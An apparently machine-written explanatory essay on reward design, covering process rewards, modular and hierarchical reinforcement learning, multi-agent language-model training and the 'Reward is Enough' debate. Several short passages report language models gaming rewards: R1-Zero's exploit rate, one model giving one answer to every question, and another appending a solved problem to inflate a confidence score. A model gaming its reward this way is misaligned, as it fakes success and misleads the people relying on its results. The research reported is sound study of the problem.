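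These results are compatible because Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions and did not train the language model to score well on it. The reward model could favour a bad solution only if the language model happened to produce one that it overrated. Under reinforcement learning, the language model has thousands of chances to produce solutions that the reward model overrates, and training then makes such solutions more frequent. DeepSeek itself says that process reward models are useful for ranking solutions.

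How the designer combines the step scores also matters. If each correct step earns 1 point, a wrong solution can beat a right one by including twenty true but pointless statements. Lightman and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the probabilities that the steps were correct, so an extra step could never raise the score.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. In a simple version, if pₜ is that chance after step t, the rewards add up to

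$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - p_{t-1}) = p_T - p_0$$

A pointless statement receives no reward because it doesn't change the chance of solving the problem. Rewarding changes in this chance applies learning progress to a single problem and has the same structure as a potential-based bonus. The paper reports that adding such rewards made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as outcome rewards alone. However, the chances are estimates, so a model could still learn to write steps that raise the estimate without improving its real chance of success.

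Outcome rewards are useful only where a program can check the answer. They also reward flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, as in the sum about the cups. They don't prevent gaming either, as R1-Zero's high exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark shows.

### Models that reward themselves

Many questions have no answer key, so researchers have tried letting a language model generate its own reward. In one method, they ask the model the same question many times and reward the most common answer. If 10 of 16 attempts give 20 and the other 6 give 22, each attempt that gives 20 earns a point. This helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but otherwise training reinforces the most common wrong answer.

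Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers, but with longer training its accuracy collapsed. It had learned to give the same final answer to every question, so all its attempts agreed and earned the maximum reward. Stopping early avoided the collapse, but the designer needs some questions with known answers to tell when to stop.

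Another method rewards the model's confidence, measured by how strongly it favours some next words over others. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, found that this worked about as well on mathematics tests as rewarding correct answers. When they measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding a second problem that it had already solved to the end of its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. They did not see this exploit when the measure of confidence changed along with the model.

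Early gains from such methods are hard to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Random rewards generally failed to improve models from other families. A Qwen model that improves with a self-generated reward may therefore have learned very little from it.

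Finches also improve by judging themselves. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) argues that any learner practising without outside rewards must build an internal standard of good performance. But a finch builds its standard by memorising an adult tutor's song, usually by 35 days of age according to Kasdin and colleagues. A finch that sang the same wrong note every time would be perfectly consistent but still not match its tutor.

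## Whether separately trained parts combine into a competent whole

High local rewards for every module of a kitchen robot don't guarantee a clean kitchen. The argument for training the modules separately is that if each does as well as it can by its own reward, and they have little effect on one another, the whole robot will do well.

A simple model shows when this is sound. Let xᵢ be the choice that module i makes, and suppose the global reward is the sum of what each module contributes alone, plus a term h for their effects on one another:

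$$G(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)+h(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Suppose h can raise or lower the global reward by at most H points. If each module maximises its own fᵢ, the global reward is at least the sum of the maximum fᵢ values, minus H. No combination of choices can give more than that sum plus H, so separate training falls short of the best possible global reward by at most 2H points.

Small effects can add up, though. Ten modules form 45 pairs, so if each pair can add or subtract up to 0.05 points, H is 2.25 and the loss could reach 4.5 points. That is nearly half the total if each module contributes at most 1 point. In practice, some of these effects would probably cancel out.

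### How weakly the parts interact

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the links between its parts are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building divided into rooms, each of which is divided into cubicles. No heat passes through the outside walls, a little passes between rooms, and a lot passes between cubicles in the same room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room is nearly uniform after several hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

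Over a short period, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what will happen.

Simon thinks this structure is common in nature even though very few conceivable systems have it. He explains why with a story about two watchmakers who each build watches from 1,000 parts. One man's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. The other builds units of ten parts that hold together, so he loses only a little work. If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted as he adds a part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

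Robot builders get a similar benefit from modules they can finish, test and keep. But a module that is still learning will change when its neighbours change, unlike a unit of a watch, which stays the same when the watchmaker joins it to others.

Some of the kitchen robot's modules also interact strongly over short periods. The time spent washing up each week may depend only on how many items the labeller marks as glass, an overall quantity like a room's temperature, but whether a particular wine glass survives depends on the label it gets at that moment. The labeller and the arm therefore don't form a nearly decomposable system, although the labeller and the floor-cleaning module might.

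The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different difficulty in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He accepted that perception consists of modules with little access to the rest of the mind. In a well-known illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them and found them equal. But he argued that central thought, which settles what a person believes, can draw on anything they know. A robot deciding whether to bake an almond cake might need to know about a guest's allergy, a broken oven or a change in the date of the dinner. Its designer can't list all the relevant facts in advance, so she can't safely restrict a planning module to a few inputs.

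This claim concerns information in human minds, not rewards. A planner could receive every other module's output and still have its own reward. But it would then depend on all the other modules, so the premise that parts interact weakly is least plausible for the module that coordinates the rest.

### Leaving by the wrong door

The argument can fail even when the boundary between two parts is clear. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) studies agents whose programmer divides a task into subtasks. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends and a local reward that depends on how it ends.

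In his example, a robot in the left-hand room of a small maze has to reach a goal in the right-hand room, and it loses 1 point for each move. A subtask called Exit ends when the robot leaves the left-hand room by either of two doors. In a second subtask, the robot goes to the goal, which is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower.

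| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Exit's local reward is the same for both doors, so the robot takes the lower one. It then follows the shortest path to the goal and arrives two moves late, although it carried out both subtasks perfectly.

Dietterich calls this result recursively optimal, meaning each subtask's policy is the best given the policies of the subtasks it uses. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest return possible under the programmer's division of the task. Always leaving by the upper door would be hierarchically optimal, but Exit's reward gives the robot no reason to learn it.

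The programmer can fix this by adding −2 to Exit's reward for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. The totals are then −7 and −9, and the robot chooses correctly. But −2 and −6 are the values of the two doors for the rest of the task, so the programmer has to know how the rest will go before she can write the reward. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guessed values, solves the subtasks, corrects the values and repeats. It finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than learning the whole task without subtasks.

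A more serious failure occurs if the robot can also move west and the second subtask ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. From most squares, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it. Exit then sends it into the right-hand room again, and the loop repeats forever, so the robot never reaches the goal even though each subtask succeeds every time. Counting only the goal as success fixes this, but Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

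If Exit ignores what comes next, the programmer can also reuse it in other tasks, and it needs no information about anything outside its room. In Dietterich's experiments, agents that ignored irrelevant information in this way learned much faster than an ordinary learner with no subtasks. Marthi, Russell and Andre, in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, describe the dilemma as a choice between risking poor behaviour and storing values that may depend on the whole world. They show that an agent can often avoid both problems by computing the value of each exit from values already learned for the higher-level tasks.

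The choice of subtasks matters too. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Sutton and colleagues, recommends subtasks that keep the main task's rewards and add a bonus for the state where they end. Suppose the robot's shortest route to the sink crosses a wet floor, where it loses 5 points. A subtask that rewards only a quick arrival sends it across the wet floor. A reward-respecting subtask includes the 5-point loss, so the robot goes round if the detour loses fewer points.

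In small grid worlds, such subtasks helped planning more than the alternatives did. The study leaves larger neural networks for future work, so it isn't clear how well the results would apply to a robot. The bonus also has to suit the rest of the task. Dietterich's robot loses reward for every move while leaving the room, but it still uses the wrong door because Exit's final reward is the same for both doors.

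### Three fruits and one body

The subtasks in the maze take turns, but many modules have to share control of the robot at the same time. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a simple way to do this. Each module learns Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action now, measured by that module's own reward. An arbitrator adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

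When the global reward is the sum of the local rewards, this seems bound to work. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how it can fail. An agent stands on a grid with a wall to the south and a fruit one step away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit is worth 1 point and has its own module. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are

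$$\text{stay: } 3\times 0.9 = 2.7 \qquad\qquad \text{move: } 1 + 2\times 0.9^2 = 2.62$$

If the agent stays where it is by walking into the wall, each module counts on getting its fruit on the next step, for 0.9. If the agent moves north, it gets that fruit immediately, but the other two are now two steps away, so each is worth only 0.81. (Laroche and colleagues also discount the first reward, which multiplies both totals by 0.9 and doesn't affect the choice.) Staying has the higher total, so the agent stays. The same calculation applies on the next step, and the agent walks into the wall forever. It earns nothing, although collecting the fruits one after another would be worth

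$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 \approx 2.47$$

The mistake is that each module calculates its values as if it will choose every later action. After one wasted step, one module expects the agent to go north, another expects it to go east and the third expects it to go west, all at the same time. In general,

$$\sum_j \max_a Q_j(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a)$$

When the modules disagree, the value of giving each one its favourite action can be higher than the value of any single action they must all share. The agent then overestimates the value of situations in which it has not yet had to choose. In the example with three fruits, this happens at any discount factor between 0.5 and 1. Occasional random actions don't solve the problem, because the agent has calculated that waiting is better than its other options, not equally good.

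To fix this, each module must evaluate what the whole agent will actually do. If the agent will go north, then east, then west, the three modules' values are 1, 0.81 and 0.66, which add up to the correct 2.47. Waiting for one step first would be worth 0.9 × 2.47 = 2.22, so the agent moves. Russell and Zimdars show that learning with Sarsa makes this correction, because it updates each module's values using the action the agent actually took. Modules trained this way produce the best policy for the whole agent. Q-learning instead uses the action that is best for each module, which leads to worse behaviour overall.

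However, a module can't predict what the agent will do without the information the other modules have. Laroche and colleagues prove that their version of the repair finds the best policy if every module receives the full state of the environment. Their maze game, Pac-Boy, has two ghosts, 75 possible fruit positions and about 10²⁸ full states. A module that receives only the agent's position and its own fruit has 152 states. Designers would have to give up this reduction to get the guarantee, though it is the main reason to use separate modules.

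The repair worked well in Pac-Boy even without the guarantee. At a discount factor of 0.9, self-centred modules, which assumed they would control the agent, sent it to the middle of the maze, where it waited until a ghost came close. Modules that used their limited information to predict the agent's joint policy came close to the best possible play. So did self-centred modules with a discount factor of 0.4, because an agent that values only nearby fruit has less reason to wait. But with a small amount of random noise in the rewards, these short-sighted modules could not detect distant fruit. The modules that predicted the joint policy did better even when the noise had 100 times the variance.

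Self-centred values can also suit a learner with little data. Laroche and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples from a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits. With so few examples, the networks learned the self-centred values more easily than the values of the whole task. An agent that knew the true values of the whole task would still have done better than one that knew the sum of the self-centred values. The advantage of self-centred values tended to disappear when the discount factor was close to 1 and the agent began to get stuck.

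### Modules that use different scales

Adding Q-values also requires the modules to measure their rewards on the same scale, which can be a problem if different people design them. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, study a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Suppose the modules have these values:

| Action | Food | Wolf | Total | Total with wolf values × 10 |
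|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| East | 9 | 9 | 18 | 99 |
| South | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The rabbit goes east, which is a good compromise. If the wolf module's designer had multiplied all its rewards by 10, the module would still rank the actions the same way, but the rabbit would go south and might starve. When Simpkins and Isbell made this change in their simulation, a rabbit that added Q-values performed worse.

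They cite a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that no method of combining modules can avoid every problem of this kind. With three or more actions, no method can do all of the following:

- work with any set of modules
- choose an action that every module prefers
- compare two actions without being affected by a third
- ignore the scale of each module's values
- prevent any one module from always getting its way

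The result follows from Arrow's theorem about voting, with modules in place of voters. It matters most when modules come from different teams, since a designer who trains them all can choose their reward scales. But that designer must then decide how much each module's goal matters, which is the same problem as choosing the weights in a robot's walking reward.

Simpkins and Isbell instead train an arbitrator to decide which module should control the rabbit at each moment. When the wolf is close, the arbitrator learns to give the wolf module control. Multiplying that module's rewards by 10 had no effect on performance. The comparison with the other rabbit is not quite fair, because the researchers trained the arbitrator on the same score they used in the test. The arbitrator can also choose only an action that some module ranks highest, so it would never go east in the table. Russell and Zimdars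 argue that modules should report values for every action instead of recommending one.

The designer doesn't have to adjust the modules' rewards to one another, but she still has to write a global reward for the whole rabbit, because the arbitrator needs one.

### Better parts and a worse robot

Engineers often improve a system one module at a time, but a better module can make the whole system worse, even after they retrain the modules that use its output. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a self-defeating improvement. They observed it in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras.

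An extreme example shows why retraining may not help. Suppose the labeller calls every glass item steel and every steel item glass. Its accuracy is 0%, but a retrained arm can handle every item correctly by treating "steel" as glass and "glass" as steel. If an engineer then replaces the labeller with one that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes at random, the arm can't tell which labels are wrong. No amount of retraining lets it handle every item correctly, so the robot breaks more glasses even though the new labeller is more accurate.

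Changes that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects fake medical images and tries to improve itself while in use. In one run, it accepted seven changes in a single round after each had passed as safe by itself. The system then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fake ones, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten further rounds did not fix this. These were changes to one system, not separately trained modules, but anyone who upgrades several modules at once has the same problem. Checking every combination of seven changes takes 127 tests, compared with seven to check each change alone.

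### A record score in Ms. Pac-Man

The best-known successful system with separate rewards uses the design that fails with three fruits, but makes a different assumption about the future. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with a separate module for each pellet, fruit and ghost. The researchers tested it from the game's usual start and from random points in games that people had played.

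| Player | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning system | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, a standard method, with the same object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

Each module calculates its values as if the agent will move at random from now on, not as if the module will be in control. This assumption is false, but all the modules share it, so their values add up to the correct value of moving at random and the agent has no reason to wait forever. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy is generally good but not optimal. Laroche and colleagues found the assumption's main weakness in Pac-Boy, where it kept the agent from collecting fruit near ghosts because moving at random beside a ghost is dangerous, even if moving carefully isn't.

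The researchers gave the system much knowledge about the game. They extracted every object's position from the screen, told the system what each object was worth, and added a 1,000-point penalty for touching a ghost. They had it learn separately how to reach each location on each of the four maps, which required nearly 1,800 value functions. Each covered about 1,000 states, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for the whole screen.

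They also had to correct the scales by hand. When only a few pellets were left, the penalties for ghosts outweighed the value of the pellets, and the agent had trouble finishing levels. The researchers noticed this by watching it play. They rescaled the values of everything that earned points to between 0 and 1 and reduced the weight on ghosts to match.

A3C received the same object positions and hardly improved, so this information alone doesn't explain the high score. But every version of the divided system tested on this game also used other knowledge that A3C didn't receive, so the results don't show how much of the score came from dividing the reward. A simpler experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with fruits gives better evidence. The divided system clearly beat a standard learner with the same network, and neither had additional knowledge.

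The Ms. Pac-Man modules also differ from the kitchen robot's. Each one learns to move towards or away from some object, and could control the agent by itself. The robot's vision module can't control anything, and its arm controller can't do much without vision. So Ms. Pac-Man is evidence that an agent can divide its goals among modules, but weaker evidence that it can divide its abilities.

### Combining skills with logic

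*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a stricter kind of combination, in which an agent solves new tasks without further learning. The designer defines each new task by joining old ones with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the robot has learned to fetch something made of glass and to fetch something clean. If we ignore the distance to each object, the robot stores, for each task, a value of 1 for every object in the kitchen that suits the task and 0 for every object that doesn't.

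| Object | Glass | Clean | Glass and clean | Glass or clean | Not clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean glass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dirty glass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean bowl | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dirty bowl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. The robot has to store separate values for each object. If it stored just one value for each place it could stand, a spot between a dirty glass and a clean bowl would have a high value for both tasks, though neither object is a clean glass.

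The number of possible tasks grows extremely fast with the number of learned tasks. Two learned tasks can distinguish four kinds of object, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. Three learned tasks give 256, and four give 65,536. The paper proves that the agent solves every such task optimally, and demonstrates the method with an agent that moves between four rooms.

A later analysis makes this a less impressive example of combining skills. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that the agent can learn just two tasks, one in which every goal counts and one in which none does, and assemble all the others from them, including "glass" and "clean". In their experiments, learning more tasks did not improve performance. The agent has learned a single skill, how to reach each goal, and the logical operations determine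 which goals count.

They also give a counterexample showing that when actions have random results, the agent may need to consider a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of goals. For example, if the floor is slippery, the robot might slide into the dirty glass on its way to the clean one. If touching an object ends the task, the best route depends on whether a dirty glass would also be acceptable, so the robot can't learn one route to each object and reuse it in every task. With ten objects, there are 1,024 possible sets of acceptable ones.

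The method also applies only to tasks that consist of reaching a goal, such as "fetch a clean glass", and not to tasks like "keep the kitchen clean while cooking". No combination of "and", "or" and "not" specifies how an agent should use its memory and its hand together.

### Training teams of language models

Engineers now face the same problem with teams of language models. In a typical team, an orchestrator divides a question among sub-agents, which search for information or write code, and then combines their answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes three ways to train such a team. Engineers can train only the orchestrator, train all the models together, or train each model's policy separately using a centralised critic, which predicts the team's score. According to the paper, separate training is the most flexible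 method but needs the most engineering.

Some developers train only one part. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) reports that the developers of the model Kimi K2.5 kept its sub-agents fixed while they trained the orchestrator, partly to make credit assignment clearer. If the sub-agents can't change, the orchestrator's environment stays the same during training, and it can learn which instructions work with them. However, it can only learn to work around the sub-agents' weaknesses, because this training can't fix them.

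*Dr. MAS* (2026) trains several language models together, with a single reward for the success or failure of the whole attempt. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average of a group of attempts:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

This can train a model badly if it takes part in only some attempts. Suppose the team succeeds 60% of the time, but the orchestrator calls one sub-agent mainly when an attempt is going badly, and only 20% of those attempts succeed. With the team's mean of 0.6 and standard deviation of 0.49, the sub-agent's average score is (0.2 − 0.6)/0.49, or about −0.8. Training then discourages most of what the sub-agent does, even if its actions help. Dr. MAS instead uses a separate mean and standard deviation for each model. The sub-agent's average score becomes 0, with +2 for a success and −0.5 for a failure, so training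 favours what it did in the successful attempts.

Models can also learn at different speeds without anyone intending it. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* points out that, in a common set-up, a role that produces more samples also receives more updates. In a team with one planner and four searchers, the searchers' model could therefore receive about four times as many updates as the planner's.

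All these cases provide little evidence about local rewards because the models learn mainly from the team's result. *Optimas* (2025) tests local rewards more directly in systems that combine language models with other tools. It gives each component a learned local reward and keeps adjusting these rewards so that they agree with the whole system's performance. Each component can then improve on its own, whether it is a language model that engineers can retrain, one they can only send requests to, or a program that chooses which model to use. The paper reports that this method outperformed strong alternatives on five practical tasks.

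Continual adjustment addresses the problem of the softer gripper, which suddenly made the labeller's carefully designed reward wrong. With Optimas, the engineer could run the whole robot with the new gripper and use the results to correct that reward. But she would still need a way to score the whole robot, and enough runs to learn how each module's behaviour affects that score. Between corrections, a module could also start behaving in ways that its learned reward scores too highly, so the modules that improve fastest would most need frequent checks against the global reward.

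## One reward or many: the arguments

If a designer has to keep checking local rewards against the global one, she may wonder why she needs local rewards at all. Silver and colleagues think she doesn't. Their argument has three steps:

1. A rich environment, such as the natural world, demands many abilities from any agent that does well in it.
2. Behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities.
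3. A powerful enough agent can learn such behaviour by trial and error.

They conclude that no ability needs an objective of its own, because perception, memory and language will all develop as ways of earning reward.

One of their examples is an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may need to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and even build a corporation. They also think the choice of reward matters little. For example, a squirrel that minimised its hunger and one that minimised its pain would both have to see, move about and handle objects.

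### One goal in the game of Go

Supporters of a single reward take their main evidence from the board game Go. Researchers used to divide the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and gave each its own method, such as memorising sequences for openings and searching locally for tactics. They had great trouble combining these methods. DeepMind's program AlphaZero instead received a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It found new openings, learned how local battles affect each other, and played safe when it was ahead. The same method produced different skills in chess and shogi.

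Silver and colleagues say that a single goal also solves the problem of integration. In Dietterich's maze, a reward for the whole trip would have been lower when the agent took the wrong door. But sharing a goal doesn't guarantee that the parts will learn to work together. If a labeller never reports cracked glasses and an arm has no special grip for them, both can stay that way even if they receive the global reward.

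Go is also unusually well suited to a single reward, because the rules are exact, the final score is never wrong, and a program can play against itself millions of times. AlphaZero had one reward, but its designers also gave it the rules and a search procedure, and they trained its network on two signals, one for predicting the winner and one for matching the moves selected by the search. Silver and colleagues accept that their examples are far narrower than the environments animals face.

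### What an environment demands

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticises Silver and colleagues for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the claim that maximising behaviour must show the abilities. If "demands" means that no agent can maximise reward without the ability, then a maximiser has the ability by definition. The argument therefore depends on how much an environment demands, which has to be shown case by case.

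Silver and colleagues suggest that a goal as simple as battery life could require a wide variety of abilities. But a robot rewarded for keeping its battery full could sit on its charger all day. They could reply that over many years the charger will break and the owner will move house, so the robot will need to repair things and make arrangements with people. Whether it prepares for this depends on how much weight it gives to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full value, so the robot has almost no incentive to prepare for its charger breaking next year.

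Vacslav Glukhov, in a paper also called *Reward Is Not Enough*, rejects the thesis more broadly and argues that reward maximisation doesn't explain perception, language or most of the other abilities on the list. Course slides from McGill University present *Reward Is Enough* as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be a single description of all these problems. On that reading, the paper's lack of specific evidence matters less, but it also gives engineers less reason to abandon separate objectives.

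### Evolution and learning in one lifetime

Byrnes's main complaint, in his own *Reward Is Not Enough*, is that the paper doesn't clearly separate evolution from learning within a lifetime. Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, and over many generations it has produced eyes, memory and language. If this is what "maximising reward" means, Byrnes considers the thesis trivially true. Within a single lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false, because brains also learn by predicting what they will sense, and they contain fixed circuits and several kinds of reward signal. In his songbird and spider examples, one reward for the whole brain would teach some part of it the wrong lesson.

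Silver and colleagues list hunger, pain, survival time and reproductive success as rewards a squirrel might maximise. A squirrel can learn from hunger because it gets hungry every day, but it dies only once, so it can't learn from experience how to avoid dying. Byrnes gives "Don't die" as an example of a goal that can't work as a reward during an animal's life.

Silver and colleagues recognise the distinction near the end of their paper. They suggest that evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that learning from an intrinsic reward, which serves evolution's goal but isn't identical to it, may explain how that brain becomes an adult's. They also accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. They leave the innate knowledge of artificial agents to the designers. Their thesis therefore allows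 evolution or engineers to do quite a lot before learning from reward begins.

Byrnes makes the same distinction for AI. Reward could guide only an outer search over possible agents, or it could train an agent's thinking while the agent runs. He expects advanced AI to use reward in the second way, and he argues that such an agent will also need parts that reward doesn't train directly, such as a self-supervised predictor. He anticipates the reply that this would still be reinforcement learning with a more sophisticated algorithm, and says he wouldn't object to that.

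Silver and colleagues nearly give this reply when they allow that an agent may pursue reward through internal subgoals, such as learning a model. The dispute is therefore narrower than it seems from the papers' titles. Both sides accept that an agent may contain many training signals, but they disagree about whether designers have to supply them or a learner with one reward could find them itself.

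### How much experience one reward needs

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience their agent would need. They acknowledge that the amount depends on the environment and the algorithm, and that learning will fail in some environments.

The pebble collector shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that quarrying pebbles takes ten correct steps in a row, that the agent has ten options at each step, and that it gets no reward until the last step. If it chooses at random, each attempt has a 1 in 10 billion chance of success, so at one attempt per second it would need about 300 years on average. Meanwhile, it can earn a steady reward by picking up pebbles from the beach. The best policy may well involve quarrying, but the agent is unlikely to discover that by chance.

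Silver and colleagues answer that a good agent would supplement the raw reward by learning a value function, which gives it feedback before the reward arrives, or a model that lets it plan. It could also watch other agents. A value function helps mainly after the agent has had some success, so it does little for the first quarry. Planning and watching people could help there, but an agent usually learns a model from prediction errors, which are an extra training signal like the one EfficientZero relied on.

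Silver and colleagues say that researchers who avoid this problem with simplifying assumptions may only be postponing difficulties that any broadly capable agent must face. They may be right, but this makes the third step of the argument a conjecture about future algorithms.

### One number for conflicting goals

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object instead to the reward being a single number. They want the agent to receive a list of numbers, such as one each for cleanliness, breakages and energy. Their proposal concerns the goals of the whole agent and doesn't require a separate reward for each module.

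They agree that a single number is enough for learning, imitation and simple forms of language. They doubt it is enough for social life, where an agent may want to persuade someone to do something without losing that person's trust.

Part of their case is mathematical. Adding up goals with fixed weights can rule out some good compromises, as happened with the robot that was equally good at glasses and pans. Fixed weights also can't express an absolute priority. Suppose the owner will accept no extra risk of injury for a cleaner kitchen. If the robot loses 1,000 points for an injury and earns 1 for a clean plate, an extra injury risk of 1 in 10,000 lowers its expected score by only 0.1 points, so it will take that risk to wash one more plate. A larger penalty reduces the risk the robot will accept, but never to zero.

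A list of rewards also makes it easier to adapt when the goals change. Suppose the robot has two ways of washing up:

| | Plates washed | Average breakages | Total if a breakage costs 2 | Total if a breakage costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 5 |

The owner replaces her cheap plates with porcelain, so the penalty for a breakage rises from 2 to 10. A robot that has learned about plates and breakages separately can recalculate the totals and slow down immediately, but one that has learned only the totals, 8 and 5.8, keeps washing fast until it has broken enough porcelain to correct them.

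Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases, and argue that researchers should first solve the general problem of maximizing a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

Their argument from biology is less convincing. They note that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait, and that food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. They conclude that no single signal could combine these objectives. But a single reward function can take hunger as an input, as the one in the boxes experiment did, so the changing value of food rules out only a fixed weight on food.

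Vamplew and colleagues also consider whether an agent with one reward could develop several internal ones, much as evolution's single criterion led to animals with many drives. They think designers should build in several rewards anyway, because the agent would otherwise have to change its own internal structure to get them.

### Training signals in the brain

The most detailed case for many training signals comes from neuroscience. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) propose that different areas of the brain learn by minimizing different cost functions (also called loss functions), and that these functions change as the animal develops. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces errors in predicting what the animal sees.

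They illustrate the idea with faces. An area of a baby's brain might first learn to detect faces from a crude built-in rule, such as two dots above a line. Once it can find faces, signals from areas that deal with social rewards could train it to tell expressions apart.

They give two reasons why evolution might work this way. Genes may be able to specify a cost function with much less information than a finished skill, just as a coach can score dives without being able to describe every muscle movement. Evolution could also improve the brain's general learning method and its cost functions independently. A better learning method would help every area that uses it, while a change to one area's cost function could improve that area without disturbing the others.

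Marblestone and colleagues present all this as hypotheses and explain why they are hard to test. Two brain areas that learn different things may have different cost functions, or they may have the same one but receive different data. An area connected to the eyes and an area connected to the ears would develop different skills even if both only learned to predict their inputs. The proposal also allows for slow learning across the whole brain alongside faster learning in each area, which leaves room for a global reward.

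Marblestone has since taken up Byrnes's version of the idea. In his essay for Asterisk, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly fixed steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem supplies the training signals. This raises the problem of how genes can attach a feeling such as shame to a situation that never arose during evolution, such as making a mistake in front of a famous scientist.

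Byrnes answers that parts of the learning subsystem predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose a child blushes when an adult glares at her. One predictor learns which of her thoughts tend to come just before blushing. At first these may be thoughts about glaring faces, but later they can include abstract ones, such as the idea of losing a colleague's respect. The predictor then triggers blushing in the new situation. Byrnes suggests that a brain may have hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

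As evidence, Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits a steering subsystem full of specialised circuits, but such circuits could control breathing, temperature and reflexes without training anything. Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details". In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told the podcaster Patel that his belief in many specific loss functions is a "personal hunch".

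### Twenty kinds of dopamine neuron

The fruit fly provides firmer evidence because researchers have mapped its neurons individually. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic* describes the part of the fly's brain that links smells with good or bad outcomes. About 2,000 cells carry information through its 15 compartments. Twenty types of dopamine neuron serve this region, and each type reaches only one or two compartments. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, a later map, also counts about 20 types.

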